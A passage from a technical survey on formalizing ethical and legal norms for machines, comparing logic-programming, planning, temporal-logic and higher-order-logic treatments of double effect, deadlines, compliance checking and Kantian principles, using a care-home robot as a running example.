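Pushing leads to a crash with the bystander, and that crash prevents the crash with the five workmen. In Switch, pulling the lever prevents the crash with the five, while the crash on the side track prevents nothing. The program's only answer set contains the switch action. If the programmer swaps the numbers of people on the two tracks, switching also becomes impermissible.

Berreby and colleagues chose causal chains because counterfactuals can miss causes. In their example, Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't. Because the bottle would have broken anyway, a counterfactual test doesn't identify Suzy's throw as the cause. Testing whether the good effect would have occurred without the harm has the same weakness. If an agent kills someone to achieve an end that a backup would otherwise have achieved, the test wrongly classifies the death as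 a side effect.

They merge the doctrine's conditions on means and on intention, on the ground that using an event as a means is equivalent to intending it. Their program therefore can't distinguish the two cars, since the dog's death is not a means to anything. But it needs little search. They note that this version of the problem is mostly stratified, meaning that predicates generally don't depend on themselves through negation, so the program can work out the consequences of each available act step by step.

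### Counterfactuals as propositional rules

Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, test means with a counterfactual: if the harm had not occurred, would the goal have failed? They work through two cases of bombing in wartime. In terror bombing, the killing of civilians is supposed to frighten the enemy into ending the war:

```
war_ends :- terror.
terror :- civilians_killed.
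civilians_killed :- city_bombed.
```

In tactical bombing, the attack destroys a military target and kills the same number of civilians nearby:

```
war_ends :- target_destroyed.
target_destroyed :- target_bombed.
civilians_killed :- target_bombed.
```

The program first finds an explanation for what happened, in this case the bombing. It then adds a condition to the rule for `civilians_killed` so that it can remove the deaths, and checks whether the war still ends. The war goes on in the terror program, so the deaths were a means and the act is impermissible, whereas it ends in the tactical program, so the deaths were a side effect. Evaluating propositional rules this way takes polynomial time once the explanation is fixed, but finding an explanation may require search in larger programs. Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* describes a working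 prototype, QUALM.

The programmer has to choose the right counterfactual. Suppose two allied countries each kill civilians, and either country's killings would be enough to end the war. Removing only one country's killings would not change the outcome, so each country's killings would pass the test if considered alone. Pereira and Saptawijaya treat the bombing as a joint act and remove both countries' killings.

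They also model the Loop case, in which the side track leads back to the five people and the trolley stops only because it hits a man standing there. Hitting him is a means of saving the five, so double effect forbids diverting the trolley, yet 56% of respondents in the study by Hauser and colleagues accepted it. The philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect permits it, because it distinguishes acting *in order to* hit the man from acting *because* he will be hit. The program reproduces this by also checking whether the man would have escaped if nobody had pushed him. In Loop nobody pushed him, so the counterfactual fails and triple effect allows the act. In a variant where the agent first pushes him onto the side track, the counterfactual succeeds and both doctrines forbid the act.

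The program gives the intended verdicts, but it does so by checking who put the man on the track, whereas Kamm's distinction concerns the agent's reasons. The program would be the same for an agent that diverted the trolley in order to hit him, so that agent would also be permitted to divert it.

DCEC could record that wish because it has separate clauses for intention and means. But dropping $F_4$ to obtain triple effect would also permit Push, unless someone added a premise that the agent intends the death.

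### Judging whole plans

Robots usually carry out sequences of actions, and an action may be acceptable only because of what comes later. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, judge complete plans in a propositional planning language. Each action and each fact has a utility, and the agent's intentions are simply its goals. A plan satisfies double effect if:

1. none of its actions is bad in itself,
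2. at least one goal is good,
3. no goal is bad,
4. no harm in the final state is a means to a goal, and
5. the final state has positive total utility.

To test whether a harmful effect is a means to the goal, the program deletes that effect from some of the plan's actions and checks whether the goal still comes about. It must consider every subset of those actions, because deleting the effect from one action at a time can miss a means. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a plan that uses both a lamp and a candle to make an object visible, where the object stays visible unless both sources of light are removed. Deleting every occurrence at once would also be wrong, because if two presses of a switch turn a light on and off again, only removing a single press makes a difference.

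They proved how hard it is to check a given plan against each of six principles:

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | no action in it is bad in itself | polynomial |
| Do no harm | leaving out actions would avoid none of the final harm | coNP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | no final harm is a means to a goal | coNP-complete |
| Double effect | it meets the five conditions above | coNP-complete |
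| Utilitarianism | no reachable state has higher utility | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law | no other plan would avoid any of the final harm | PSPACE-complete |

A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets, and a violation of "do no harm" may appear in only one of them. The hardness proof uses these subsets to encode propositional consistency. Keeping an action makes a variable true and leaving it out makes the variable false, so a subset that avoids the harm corresponds to truth values that satisfy the formula. Utilitarianism and Asimov's law are harder because the program must compare the plan with everything else the agent could have done, which amounts to solving the planning problem again.

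Checking intention adds almost no computation, because conditions 2 and 3 only require the program to read through the list of goals. The hard part of double effect is condition 4, which concerns causes.

Condition 5 is too weak because it counts every fact in the final state, including those the plan does not affect. In a version of Switch where the lever kills five people to save one, the utilities of $-5$ and $+1$ total $-4$, and the plan fails. If ten other people are standing safely elsewhere, each worth $+1$, the total rises to $6$ and the plan satisfies all five conditions. $F_2$ in DCEC avoids this by counting only what the act changes.

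Whether a harm counts as a means depends on how the designer describes it. Lindner and colleagues represent the bystander in Push by a single fact, "dead on the track". If the model had one fact for lying on the track and another for being dead, deleting the death would leave a body that still stopped the trolley. The death would then count as a side effect, and the plan would fail only because they also rate pushing as bad in itself. DCEC's test avoids this problem because it removes the whole person. But removing the whole person also makes the test fail when the harm and benefit involve the same person. Deleting a single effect works well in that case, since Ada still gets treatment without the embarrassment.

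### Is propositional modelling too weak?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call Pereira and Saptawijaya's work "truly excellent" but say that propositional modelling is "insufficiently expressive". The table shows the cases for which each version can give the correct verdict under the doctrine. Most entries follow from the definitions rather than from published runs.

| Case | DCEC | Answer sets | Counterfactual rules | Plans |
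|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as means or as side effect, in the basic examples | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Harm wanted for its own sake | yes | no | if it is named as the goal | yes |
| Harm and benefit to the same person | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Harm as the means although a backup existed | no | yes | no | no |
| Two different harms, either of them sufficient | no | yes | if both are switched off | no |
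| One person under two descriptions | yes | no | no | no |
| One agent's beliefs about another's | yes | no | no | no |

The versions that need less computation decide the basic cases correctly, including both cases on which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested DCEC. The planning version can even tell the two cars apart, if killing a dog is listed among one car's goals. Where DCEC fails and one of these versions succeeds, it succeeds because it defines "means" better, and more expressive power would not have helped. The evidence therefore does not support the criticism when double effect is applied to a small, fully described situation.

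The criticism is stronger for norms that depend on how agents identify people or what they believe about each other. Even in DCEC, an agent cannot yet have beliefs about whether another agent's act complies with the doctrine, because Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define compliance outside the language of the calculus.

Every version that uses intentions needs someone to supply them. This is easy for a planner with explicit goals. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider it impossible to verify a system that reveals only its inputs and outputs, because asking it about its intentions means trusting the answer. *Towards Responsible AI (2025)* proposes estimating intentions from behaviour. It takes the lowest and highest probabilities the agent could have given a result, and defines the intention quotient as the position of the actual probability between them. If the agent could have made a result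 anywhere from 10% to 90% likely and made it 70% likely, the quotient is 0.75. In Switch, however, the rescue and the death are both impossible unless the agent pulls the lever, and both certain if it does. Both get a quotient of 1, so at that moment the measure cannot distinguish an intended effect from one that was only foreseen.

The care robot's norm requires much less, because it mentions only what the robot itself knows. If the sensors report the name of the person who fell, an ordinary predicate for "the robot has recorded a fall by $x$" is enough. If they report only the room, the designer also needs rules for working out who lives there.

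Suppose the home then exempts the robot when the robot believes that a nurse already knows about the fall. With 15 staff and robots and 100 facts, a propositional program needs 1,500 letters for what each of them believes about the facts, and 22,500 more for what each believes about those beliefs. A third level, such as whether Ana thinks the robot believes that Ben knows, adds 337,500.

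## Deadlines and duties over time

The care robot has five minutes to tell a nurse. With propositional rules, a clock outside the logic must track this deadline. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced into computer science in 1977, can express the deadline in the formula itself.

LTL describes runs. A run is an endless sequence of states, one for each tick of a clock. The logic adds these operators to propositional logic:

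| Operator | True at a state if |
|---|---|
| $X\varphi$ ("next") | $\varphi$ is true at the next state |
| $F\varphi$ ("eventually") | $\varphi$ is true now or at some later state |
| $G\varphi$ ("always") | $\varphi$ is true now and at every later state |
| $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ ("until") | $\psi$ is true now or later, and $\varphi$ is true at every state before that |

A weaker "until", $\varphi\,W\,\psi$, also allows $\psi$ never to come true, provided that $\varphi$ stays true forever.

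Suppose that one tick lasts a minute. Let $k$ stand for "the robot learns that Ada has fallen", $n$ for "the robot tells a nurse about Ada" and $d$ for "the robot calls a doctor", each true only in the minute when the event happens. Write $r$ for $k \land \neg(u \land p)$, a fall that calls for a report. With $X^5$ for five "next" operators in a row, the two sentences of the norm become

$$
\begin{aligned}
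&G(r \to N), \quad \text{where } N = n \lor Xn \lor X^2n \lor \dots \lor X^5n\\
&G\big((r \land \neg N) \to X^6 F d\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

If the deadline passes without a report, the doctor clause requires a call at some later point. As in propositional logic, this clause follows from the five-minute clause, so asserting both adds no duty after a violation. But a program can test the clauses separately. A run that satisfies the five-minute clause complies with the norm. A run that satisfies only the doctor clause breaks the norm and then makes up for it, and a run that satisfies neither breaks the norm without making up for it.

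Designers do not have to write such formulas by hand. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) uses a small rule language in which the norm would look roughly like this:

```
when fall_noticed and not (unhurt and privacy)
then tell_nurse within 5 minutes
otherwise call_doctor within 10 minutes
```

Every duty to act has a time limit in this language, so the home would have to decide how long the robot may take to call the doctor, which the original norm does not specify.

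### Duties met once, throughout or late

Duties also differ in what counts as meeting them. In *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, Governatori (2014) classifies them with examples from an Australian code for telephone companies. A company must acknowledge a complaint immediately if the customer makes it by phone. This is a punctual duty, in force at a single moment. If the complaint comes by email, the company has two working days, and one acknowledgement at any time in that period is enough, which makes this an achievement duty. While the company is investigating a disputed bill, it must not take credit action over the disputed amount. This is a maintenance duty, and a single lapse violates it. A company that misses the two-day limit must still acknowledge the complaint. Governatori calls a duty perdurant if it remains in force after being violated.

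| Duty | Example in the care home | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | Sound the alarm in the next minute | $G(k \to Xh)$ |
| Achievement | Tell a nurse within five minutes | $G(k \to N)$ |
| Maintenance | Stay with Ada until a nurse arrives | $G(k \to (s\,W\,a))$ |
| Perdurant | Tell a nurse within five minutes, or late if need be | $G(k \to N)$ and $G(k \to Fn)$ as separate tests |

If a duty is perdurant, a late message fails the test that includes the deadline but passes the test that omits it. The care robot's norm does not specify whether the duty to tell a nurse is perdurant. If it isn't, a robot that misses the deadline and calls a doctor may leave the nurses uninformed all night. Governatori's printed definition does not settle such cases well either, because it never sets the deadline. On a literal reading, a perdurant duty is violated if it is still unmet one step after it takes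 effect.

Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti (2021), in *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions*, argue that a prohibition with a time limit is not just a duty to refrain. Their example is a rule against Italian libraries lending a DVD until two years after its release. A single payment fulfils a duty to pay, but a single occasion of not lending does not fulfil the ban. This is a good reason not to treat the ban as an achievement duty, but a maintenance duty not to lend during those two years expresses it easily.

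### Acts that come too early

Akinkunmi and Babalola pointed out that if a duty is recorded only as an action and a deadline, an earlier action of the same type can discharge it. The LTL formula avoids this because $N$ covers only the time from when the robot learns of the fall. The same mistake occurs if $n$ stands for the lasting fact that a nurse has been told, instead of the event of telling one.

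Models of business processes often use lasting facts. In *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest, 2020), the effects of a task stay true until another task reverses them. If Ada falls again while $\mathit{told}$ is still true from an earlier fall, the program counts the new duty as fulfilled even though the robot has said nothing. The designer can prevent this by making every new fall set $\mathit{told}$ to false.

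Even with events, one act can discharge too many duties. If Ada falls at 10:00 and again at 10:03, a message at 10:04 satisfies the formula for both falls. This may not matter for Ada, since a nurse who comes to her room will probably deal with both, but it does matter when a tenant owes two months' rent. Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, found that an earlier temporal definition of deadlines could not handle rent at all, because it ruled out any violation after the tenant had paid once. Their logic records when each violation occurred and when the duty began, so a program can distinguish a missed payment in March from one in April and attach a repair or a punishment to each.

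Fornara and colleagues instead create a separate record each time a norm comes into force. For example, a driver who enters Milan's restricted zone between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. must pay six euros within 24 hours. Each trip into the zone creates a record with its own deadline, and only a payment recorded as being for that trip fulfils the duty. The care home could do the same by numbering each fall and requiring the message to include that number.

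Some duties, which Governatori calls preemptive, can be fulfilled before they come into force. For example, an Australian law against money laundering requires certain reports about moving cash to be submitted at some point before the cash moves. The designer therefore has to decide, for each duty, how far back a program may look for an act that fulfils it.

### Checking a program and building one

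Once the home has written its norms in LTL, it can check whether any run satisfies them all. *Computational Complexity of Standpoint LTL* (2024) gives the known result that this problem, satisfiability, is PSPACE-complete. Model checking, which tests whether every run of a given program satisfies the formula, is also PSPACE-complete. It takes more work than checking last night's log, because a program with loops has infinitely many runs. But the time grows exponentially only with the length of the formula and in proportion to the size of the program's model, so short norms are often practical to check even on large models.

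Reactive synthesis is the harder task of constructing a strategy that guarantees the norm whatever the residents and nurses do. A satisfiable norm may have no such strategy. Suppose the robot must go to its charger exactly when nobody will fall in the next hour. Many runs satisfy this rule, but to guarantee it the robot would have to predict falls.

Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that synthesis from LTL is complete for doubly exponential time. The standard method first turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a run state by state. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and its moves may depend on guesses about the future. A strategy cannot rely on guesses, so the method removes them, which can make the automaton exponentially larger again. The method then treats the result as a game between the robot and its surroundings and looks for a winning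 strategy for the robot.

Practical results are much better than the worst case suggests. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) tested language models on 1,586 problems from the 2025 synthesis competition, whose winner had solved 1,297. The models proposed a circuit, or a counter-strategy for tasks they classified as impossible, and a model checker tested each proposal. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 problems at the first attempt. It solved 1,467 with up to two rounds of correction, each of which gave it the run on which its proposal had failed. With its reasoning switched off, it solved only 123. Nobody has to trust the language model, because the model checker certifies every accepted solution. If no proposal passes, however, the home does not learn whether a strategy exists.

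*Natural Synthesis* also asked for designs that work for any number of clients, just as a manufacturer might want one controller for homes of every size. This problem is undecidable, and so is checking a proposed solution. The tests therefore covered only particular numbers of clients, and the designs remain unproved for larger numbers.

Another way to reduce the work is to restrict the formulas. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) uses combinations of safety and guarantee requirements. Any violation of a safety requirement can be detected after finitely many steps, as can any fulfilment of a guarantee requirement. The paper calls these combinations "obligations", though the term has nothing to do with duties. They need only simple automata, which a program can minimize in polynomial time. At least 262 of 959 distinct competition problems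 fall into this class, as do 40 of 55 common patterns from the literature.

The five-minute clause is a safety requirement because any failure is clear after five minutes. The doctor clause is not a safety requirement because it sets no time limit. The robot could always call later, so no finite log can show a violation. Requiring the call within ten minutes of the fall would make this clause a safety requirement too, and in this case the more precise norm is also easier to reason about.

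### Exact times, viewpoints and quantifiers

One-minute ticks can give wrong answers. If the robot notices a fall at 10:00:01 and tells a nurse at 10:05:59, it is almost a minute late, but the message comes five ticks after the fall and so satisfies the formula. One-second ticks reduce the error to less than a second, but the formula then needs 300 steps.

Metric temporal logic avoids ticks by attaching intervals of real time to the operators, as in $F_{[0,5]}\,n$. According to *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words*, satisfiability and model checking are undecidable when a formula describes what is true at every instant of real time. This is because a formula can require that whatever happens in one minute happens again exactly a minute later. If the events in a minute represent the contents of a computer's memory, the formula can copy that memory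 from each minute to the next. The memory has no limit because a minute has room for any number of events.

A norm such as "within five minutes" does not need exact times. If the logic excludes single-point intervals, satisfiability is complete for exponential space, so a program that decides it may need exponentially much memory but always finishes. *Generalizing Non-Punctuality for Timed Temporal Logic with Freeze Quantifiers* (2021) proves the same complexity for a strictly more expressive logic, which can store the time of an event and compare later events with it. The home would lose only norms with exact times, such as "check on Ada again exactly thirty minutes after the fall", and "between 29 and 31 minutes" would work just as well.

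Reasoning about time and points of view together can require just as much computation. *Computational Complexity of Standpoint LTL* studies operators for what holds according to a given standpoint, such as the nurse's or the family's. Adding them to LTL raises the complexity of satisfiability to exponential space, contrary to an earlier claim that it stays in PSPACE. It does stay in PSPACE if no temporal operator occurs inside a standpoint operator. This restriction allows "according to the nurse, Ada is unhurt" but not "according to the nurse, Ada will recover."

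Adding quantifiers makes temporal reasoning even harder. *Efficient First-Order Temporal Logic for Infinite-State Systems* reports that, unlike ordinary first-order logic, first-order temporal logic has no proof search that eventually confirms every valid formula, even with two variables and only one-place predicates. For the full logic, this follows from the halting problem. A temporal formula can express that a computer program with given steps never stops, and this formula is valid exactly when the program runs forever. If a search could confirm every valid formula, running it alongside the program would reveal whether the program halts, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

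The monodic fragment, which allows at most one free variable inside a temporal operator, makes a complete proof search possible again. But *A Survey on Temporal Logics* (2010) notes that adding equality rules this out, and the home needs equality to require that a *different* nurse confirm each report. Artale and colleagues consider formulas with one variable, equality and descriptions of roles, such as "the nurse in charge". Validity for these formulas is undecidable if runs are infinite, or if the same people exist throughout. It is decidable for finite runs in which people may arrive but never leave, though the worst-case running time then grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. For a single night with a fixed list of residents, grounding the norm and using plain LTL is far simpler.

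### Can temporal logic express norms?

LTL formulas describe what happens, and it is disputed whether that is enough to express what ought to happen. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, which appeared at a conference on AI and law in 2015, argues that it may not be, using an invented privacy act:

1. Collecting personal information ($A$) is forbidden without a court order ($C$).
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it ($B$) makes up for the illegal collection.
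3. Collecting medical information ($D$) is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. This makes up for collecting the personal information, but the company was never permitted to collect it. The company was therefore forbidden to collect the medical information, and nothing in the act excuses that. About a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, all told Governatori that this collection was illegal.

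To write the act in LTL, Governatori represents a prohibition as $G\neg A$, "$A$ never happens". Permission, as the absence of this prohibition, is then $\neg G\neg A$, which is equivalent to $FA$, so "$A$ is permitted" becomes "$A$ eventually happens". A first attempt fails because a court order yields both $G\neg A$ and $FA$. In addition, the condition for having broken the prohibition, $G\neg A \land A$, can never be true. Governatori therefore writes the exceptions into the rules and adds an operator for violations that an agent can make up for. $\varphi \otimes \psi$ is true if $\varphi$ always holds, or if $\varphi$ fails at some point and $\psi$ holds then or later. The act becomes

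$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{N1:}\;& \neg C \to (\neg A \otimes B) & \qquad \text{N2:}\;& C \to FA\\
\text{N3:}\;& G\neg A \to G\neg D & \text{N4:}\;& FA \to FD
\end{aligned}
$$

In the company's run, $C$ is always false, $A$ and $D$ are true at time 1, and $B$ is true at time 2. N1 holds because the destruction follows the collection, and N2 holds because there is no court order. At time 1, N3 holds because $A$ happens, which makes N3's condition false, and N4 holds because $D$ happens as well. After the collection ends, neither $A$ nor $D$ happens again, so N3 and N4 still hold. The run satisfies every formula at every moment and so counts as compliant although the company broke the law, which is Governatori's paradox.

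Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies with this translation. "Permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen", since a person may never do what they are permitted to do. N3 was supposed to forbid $D$ whenever $A$ is forbidden, but it forbids $D$ only if $A$ never *happens*. They write down directly which runs comply:

$$
\begin{aligned}
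\text{fully compliant:}\;& G\big(C \lor (\neg C \land \neg A \land \neg D)\big)\\
\text{weakly compliant:}\;& F(\neg C \land A) \land G\big((\neg C \land A) \to FB\big) \land G(\neg C \to \neg D)\\
\text{violating:}\;& F\big(\neg C \land (D \lor (A \land \neg FB))\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

A weakly compliant run contains at least one illegal collection of personal information, but the company makes up for each one and never collects medical information without a court order. Every run satisfies exactly one of the three formulas. The company's run satisfies the formula for violations, because $\neg C \land D$ is true at time 1.

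The reply is right about the translation, which also makes the opposite error of counting lawful conduct as a violation. If the company collects only personal information and destroys it, N4 is false, because $A$ happens and $D$ does not. Under the formulas, the company therefore commits a violation by *not* collecting medical information. Under N2, it is likewise a violation to obtain a court order and never use it. And if the company has no order today but lawfully collects information under an order next week, N1 is false today. Alechina and colleagues avoid these mistakes in their formulas. One remaining weakness is that $FB$ sets no time limit for the destruction, and they acknowledge that a real law would.

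Governatori anticipated part of this reply, conceding that the paradox affects one formalization rather than LTL as such, and that someone could specify the compliant runs directly. But people would then have to work out beforehand which norms apply and which runs break them, and a check against formulas derived from the system's own runs would be uninformative because it would always succeed. This last objection does not apply to the three formulas above, because they come from the act and a company's program can fail a check against them.

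The objection that people do the legal reasoning is stronger. Section 3 of the act makes one permission depend on another, but the three formulas mention only the court order, because the people who wrote them had already worked out when collecting personal information is permitted. If parliament later allows collection with the customer's consent ($E$), someone has to notice that this also affects medical information and revise all three formulas. In a defeasible logic with explicit permissions, the home's lawyers could add one rule, "with consent, $A$ is permitted", and the permission to collect medical information would follow.

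LTL can imitate some of this. Let $q$ stand for "the company is permitted to collect personal information" and write

$$G(q \leftrightarrow C) \land G\big((A \lor D) \to q\big)$$

These are again the fully compliant runs, and a program can now derive whether the permission holds at a given moment. To add consent, the designer only has to change the definition of $q$ to $C \lor E$. But the logic treats $q$ like any other letter. The designer has to introduce such a letter for each permission and list every ground for it and every exception.

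Sorting the runs is also not enough for a program to determine what is permitted. If it counts an act as permitted whenever some run that isn't a violation contains it, illegal collection counts as permitted, because weakly compliant runs contain it. Governatori identifies this as the root of the paradox, and conjectures that it affects every logic that defines permission as truth in at least one more or less legal state, including standard deontic logic. Using only fully compliant runs gives the right answer before anything has gone wrong. After the first illegal collection, no fully compliant run is left, so the program would need to rank the remaining runs, much as Åqvist ranks worlds.

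Sorting runs into those that comply with a norm and those that violate it is enough for an inspector who wants to know whether the care robot broke its norm last night. But a robot that has to explain at 10:06 which duties it now has, and why, needs its norms written so that a program can derive those duties from them. Fornara and colleagues therefore avoid temporal logic and use rules that update a record of current duties as events occur.

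### Checking business processes against norms

A business process is simpler than a general program. It consists of tasks that follow one another, exclude one another or run in parallel. Without loops, every run is finite. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen study such processes in *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard*, along with achievement, maintenance and punctual duties. Each duty has a condition that triggers it, a requirement and a deadline. Checking one recorded run takes polynomial time, because a program can go through it once while keeping a list of the duties in force.

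A process can have many runs. If the robot may visit ten rooms in any order, it has 3,628,800 possible routes. A process is partially compliant if at least one run fulfils all the duties, and fully compliant if every run does. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues prove that checking partial compliance is NP-complete and checking full compliance is coNP-complete.

Their proof for partial compliance uses a known hard problem, finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. Each point becomes a task, and the tasks may run in any order. For every two points that are not directly connected, a punctual duty forbids doing one task immediately after the other. In the care home, one such norm might be "after a room with an infection, do not go straight to a room with a frail resident". An order of visits that obeys all the norms is a route of the required kind. Finding such an order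 is NP-hard even though each norm mentions only two rooms.

Full compliance can be easier to check. A process fails if any run breaks any duty, so a program can check the duties separately. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues show that checking takes polynomial time if every trigger, requirement and deadline is a single literal and the process has no loops. For an achievement duty, their program looks for a run in which the trigger occurs and the deadline then arrives with the requirement still unmet. It analyses the smallest parts of the process first, then combines the results.

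Checking even a single duty is hard when duties can contain formulas instead of just literals. Suppose the process contains a series of choices that each make one letter true or false, and the duty requires a formula to be true at the end. The process is fully compliant only if the formula is true for every combination of choices, so checking full compliance means deciding whether the formula is valid, which is coNP-complete.

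| Question | Form of the duties | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Did this run comply? | formulas | polynomial |
| Do all runs comply? | single literals | polynomial |
| Do all runs comply? | formulas | coNP-complete |
| Does any run comply with all the duties? | single literals, with punctual duties | NP-complete |

The deadline in the care robot's norm fits the polynomial case, but the exception does not, because the trigger combines a fall with the absence of another pair of conditions. The designer can replace the trigger with one letter for "a fall that calls for a report", provided that the process itself makes this letter true at the right moments. Neither result covers the doctor clause, because Colombo Tosatto and colleagues leave out duties that make up for a violation, along with perdurant ones, and treat any run with a violation as non-compliant.

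Worst-case hardness may matter little on an office computer. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and colleagues observe in *Efficient Full Compliance Checking of Concurrent Components for Business Process Models* that real process models are usually simple enough for a program to try every run, except where there is little computing power. A care home can check its robot's routine on an office computer before the night shift. But if the robot has to rearrange its round after a fall, it must find a new order on its own hardware while Ada waits.

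## Principles that quantify over principles

Some moral principles are about other principles. Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law permits people to act only on a maxim that everyone could act on. A maxim is a personal principle that links an act to a purpose, such as "I will make a false promise to get money". The formula covers every maxim, including those nobody has thought of yet.

The care home might also want a principle of this kind, such as one requiring the robot to treat like cases alike. If two residents share every relevant property, a report is due about both or about neither.

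$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\Big(\forall P\,\big(\mathit{Relevant}(P) \to (P(x) \leftrightarrow P(y))\big) \to (\mathit{Due}(x) \leftrightarrow \mathit{Due}(y))\Big)$$

The variable $P$ ranges over properties. In first-order logic variables range only over individuals, so a designer has to state the principle indirectly.

### First-order substitutes

The designer can list the relevant properties one by one, but must rewrite the principle whenever the list grows. Another option is to treat properties as individuals and write $\mathit{Has}(x, \mathit{frail})$ for "$x$ is frail". First-order variables can then range over properties, but the logic doesn't determine what these new individuals stand for. An individual that represents "unhurt and has asked for privacy" needs its own axiom, and so does every other combination, so the list of axioms is infinite.

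The designer can also leave the quantification to a program outside the logic. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, does this in a first-order modal logic called FULL. In the main example, Karli considers making a false promise to Jan to get money for travel. A procedure replaces the names in this maxim with variables and produces a universal law:

$$\forall x\,\big(\mathit{Wills}(x, \mathit{Money}(x)) \to \exists y\,\mathit{Does}(x, \mathit{falsePromise}(y))\big)$$

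The maxim is permissible if no contradiction follows from the assumption that Karli wills both this law and her own maxim. Kant's principle is therefore a rule for handling formulas. FULL can apply this rule to any given maxim, but it has no sentence that states the rule for all maxims. The rule also defines permission by the absence of a proof, so no proof search can confirm every permissible maxim.

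Olson derives that Karli's false promise is impermissible, as are murdering a rival for a job and never helping anyone. The first derivation does not need the universal law. One of its premises is that people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes a false one. Karli's own false promise breaks that condition, so nobody believes her, the promise brings no money, and her maxim contradicts itself without being universalized. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional lies and that a better premise would need a quantifier such as "most". The murder derivation does need the universal law, because Karli's plan fails only if somebody else who wants the job murders her.

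### Church's type theory

Higher-order logic can state such principles directly. The usual version is the type theory that Alonzo Church published in 1940, in which every expression has a type. The basic types are $i$ for individuals and $o$ for truth values, and $\alpha \to \beta$ is the type of functions from $\alpha$ to $\beta$.

| Expression | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathit{ada}$ | $i$ | an individual |
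| $\mathit{Fallen}$ | $i \to o$ | a property of individuals |
| $\mathit{Relevant}$ | $(i \to o) \to o$ | a property of properties |
| $\mathit{Fallen}(\mathit{ada})$ | $o$ | a sentence |

The symbol $\lambda$ builds new functions. The term $\lambda x.\,(\mathit{Unhurt}(x) \land \mathit{Privacy}(x))$ stands for the property of being unhurt and having asked for privacy, and applying it to $\mathit{ada}$ gives $\mathit{Unhurt}(\mathit{ada}) \land \mathit{Privacy}(\mathit{ada})$. The term itself defines the property, so the designer needs no extra axiom. Types also rule out the paradoxical property of being a property that does not apply to itself, because a property of type $i \to o$ accepts only individuals.

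The semantics determines which properties "every property" covers. A standard model contains a property for each way of dividing the individuals into those that have it and those that don't. For forty residents, that makes $2^{40}$ properties, about 1.1 trillion.

No program can list all the formulas that are valid in standard models. A higher-order formula can require that any property true of 0, and true of $n+1$ whenever it is true of $n$, be true of every number. If we add a few axioms for arithmetic, every remaining model has the same structure as the natural numbers. An arithmetical sentence $S$ is then true if and only if the formula "if the axioms hold, then $S$" is valid. A program that listed every valid formula would eventually list this formula or the corresponding one for $\neg S$. It could therefore decide every arithmetical sentence, including those that express whether a given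 computer program halts, and no program can do that.

Leon Henkin's semantics from 1950 also allows models with fewer properties, as long as every term still has a value. With more models there are fewer valid formulas, and a program can list them, so validity is semi-decidable, as in first-order logic. Designers of norms lose little by this, because any excuse they can write as a $\lambda$-term exists in every Henkin model.

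Proofs hold under both standard and Henkin semantics because every standard model is also a Henkin model. A countermodel could be non-standard, but Benzmüller and colleagues point out that current model finders return only finite models, which are always standard.

### Building a deontic logic out of terms

Church's logic has no operator for "must", and adding one as a function $O$ from truth values to truth values leads to absurd results. Suppose it is raining and a robot tells a nurse, as it should. "It is raining" and "the robot tells a nurse" are both true, so $O$ has to give the same result for both, which makes the rain obligatory. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, have their students prove a parallel result for "knows", that anyone who knows one truth knows all of them.

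The remedy is to treat a sentence as a function from possible worlds to truth values. Two sentences that are both true in one world can then differ in another. Benzmüller and colleagues' LogiKEy method uses this idea to turn existing higher-order provers into provers for many other logics. Logicians call the technique shallow embedding because each operator of the other logic becomes a term of higher-order logic.

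The designer first picks a logic and writes the truth conditions of its operators as terms. For "necessarily", the term is

$$\Box = \lambda\varphi.\,\lambda w.\,\forall v\,\big(R(w,v) \to \varphi(v)\big)$$

The sentence $\Box\varphi$ is true at a world $w$ if $\varphi$ is true at every world that the relation $R$ links to $w$. If $R$ links each world to its ideal worlds, and the designer requires every world to have at least one, the result is standard deontic logic.

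Conditional obligation in Åqvist's system E, which ranks worlds from better to worse, needs a longer term:

$$\bigcirc = \lambda\psi.\,\lambda\varphi.\,\lambda x.\,\forall w\,\Big(\big(\varphi(w) \land \forall y\,(\varphi(y) \to R(w,y))\big) \to \psi(w)\Big)$$

Here $R(w,y)$ means that $w$ is at least as good as $y$, and the part before the last arrow picks out the best worlds where $\varphi$ is true. For the care robot, $\varphi$ could be "Ada has fallen and no nurse heard in time" and $\psi$ "the robot calls a doctor". The term never uses $x$, the world where the robot actually is, so obligations in E do not vary from world to world.

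Quantifiers take one more definition:

$$\forall = \lambda\Phi.\,\lambda w.\,\forall x\,\Phi(x)(w)$$

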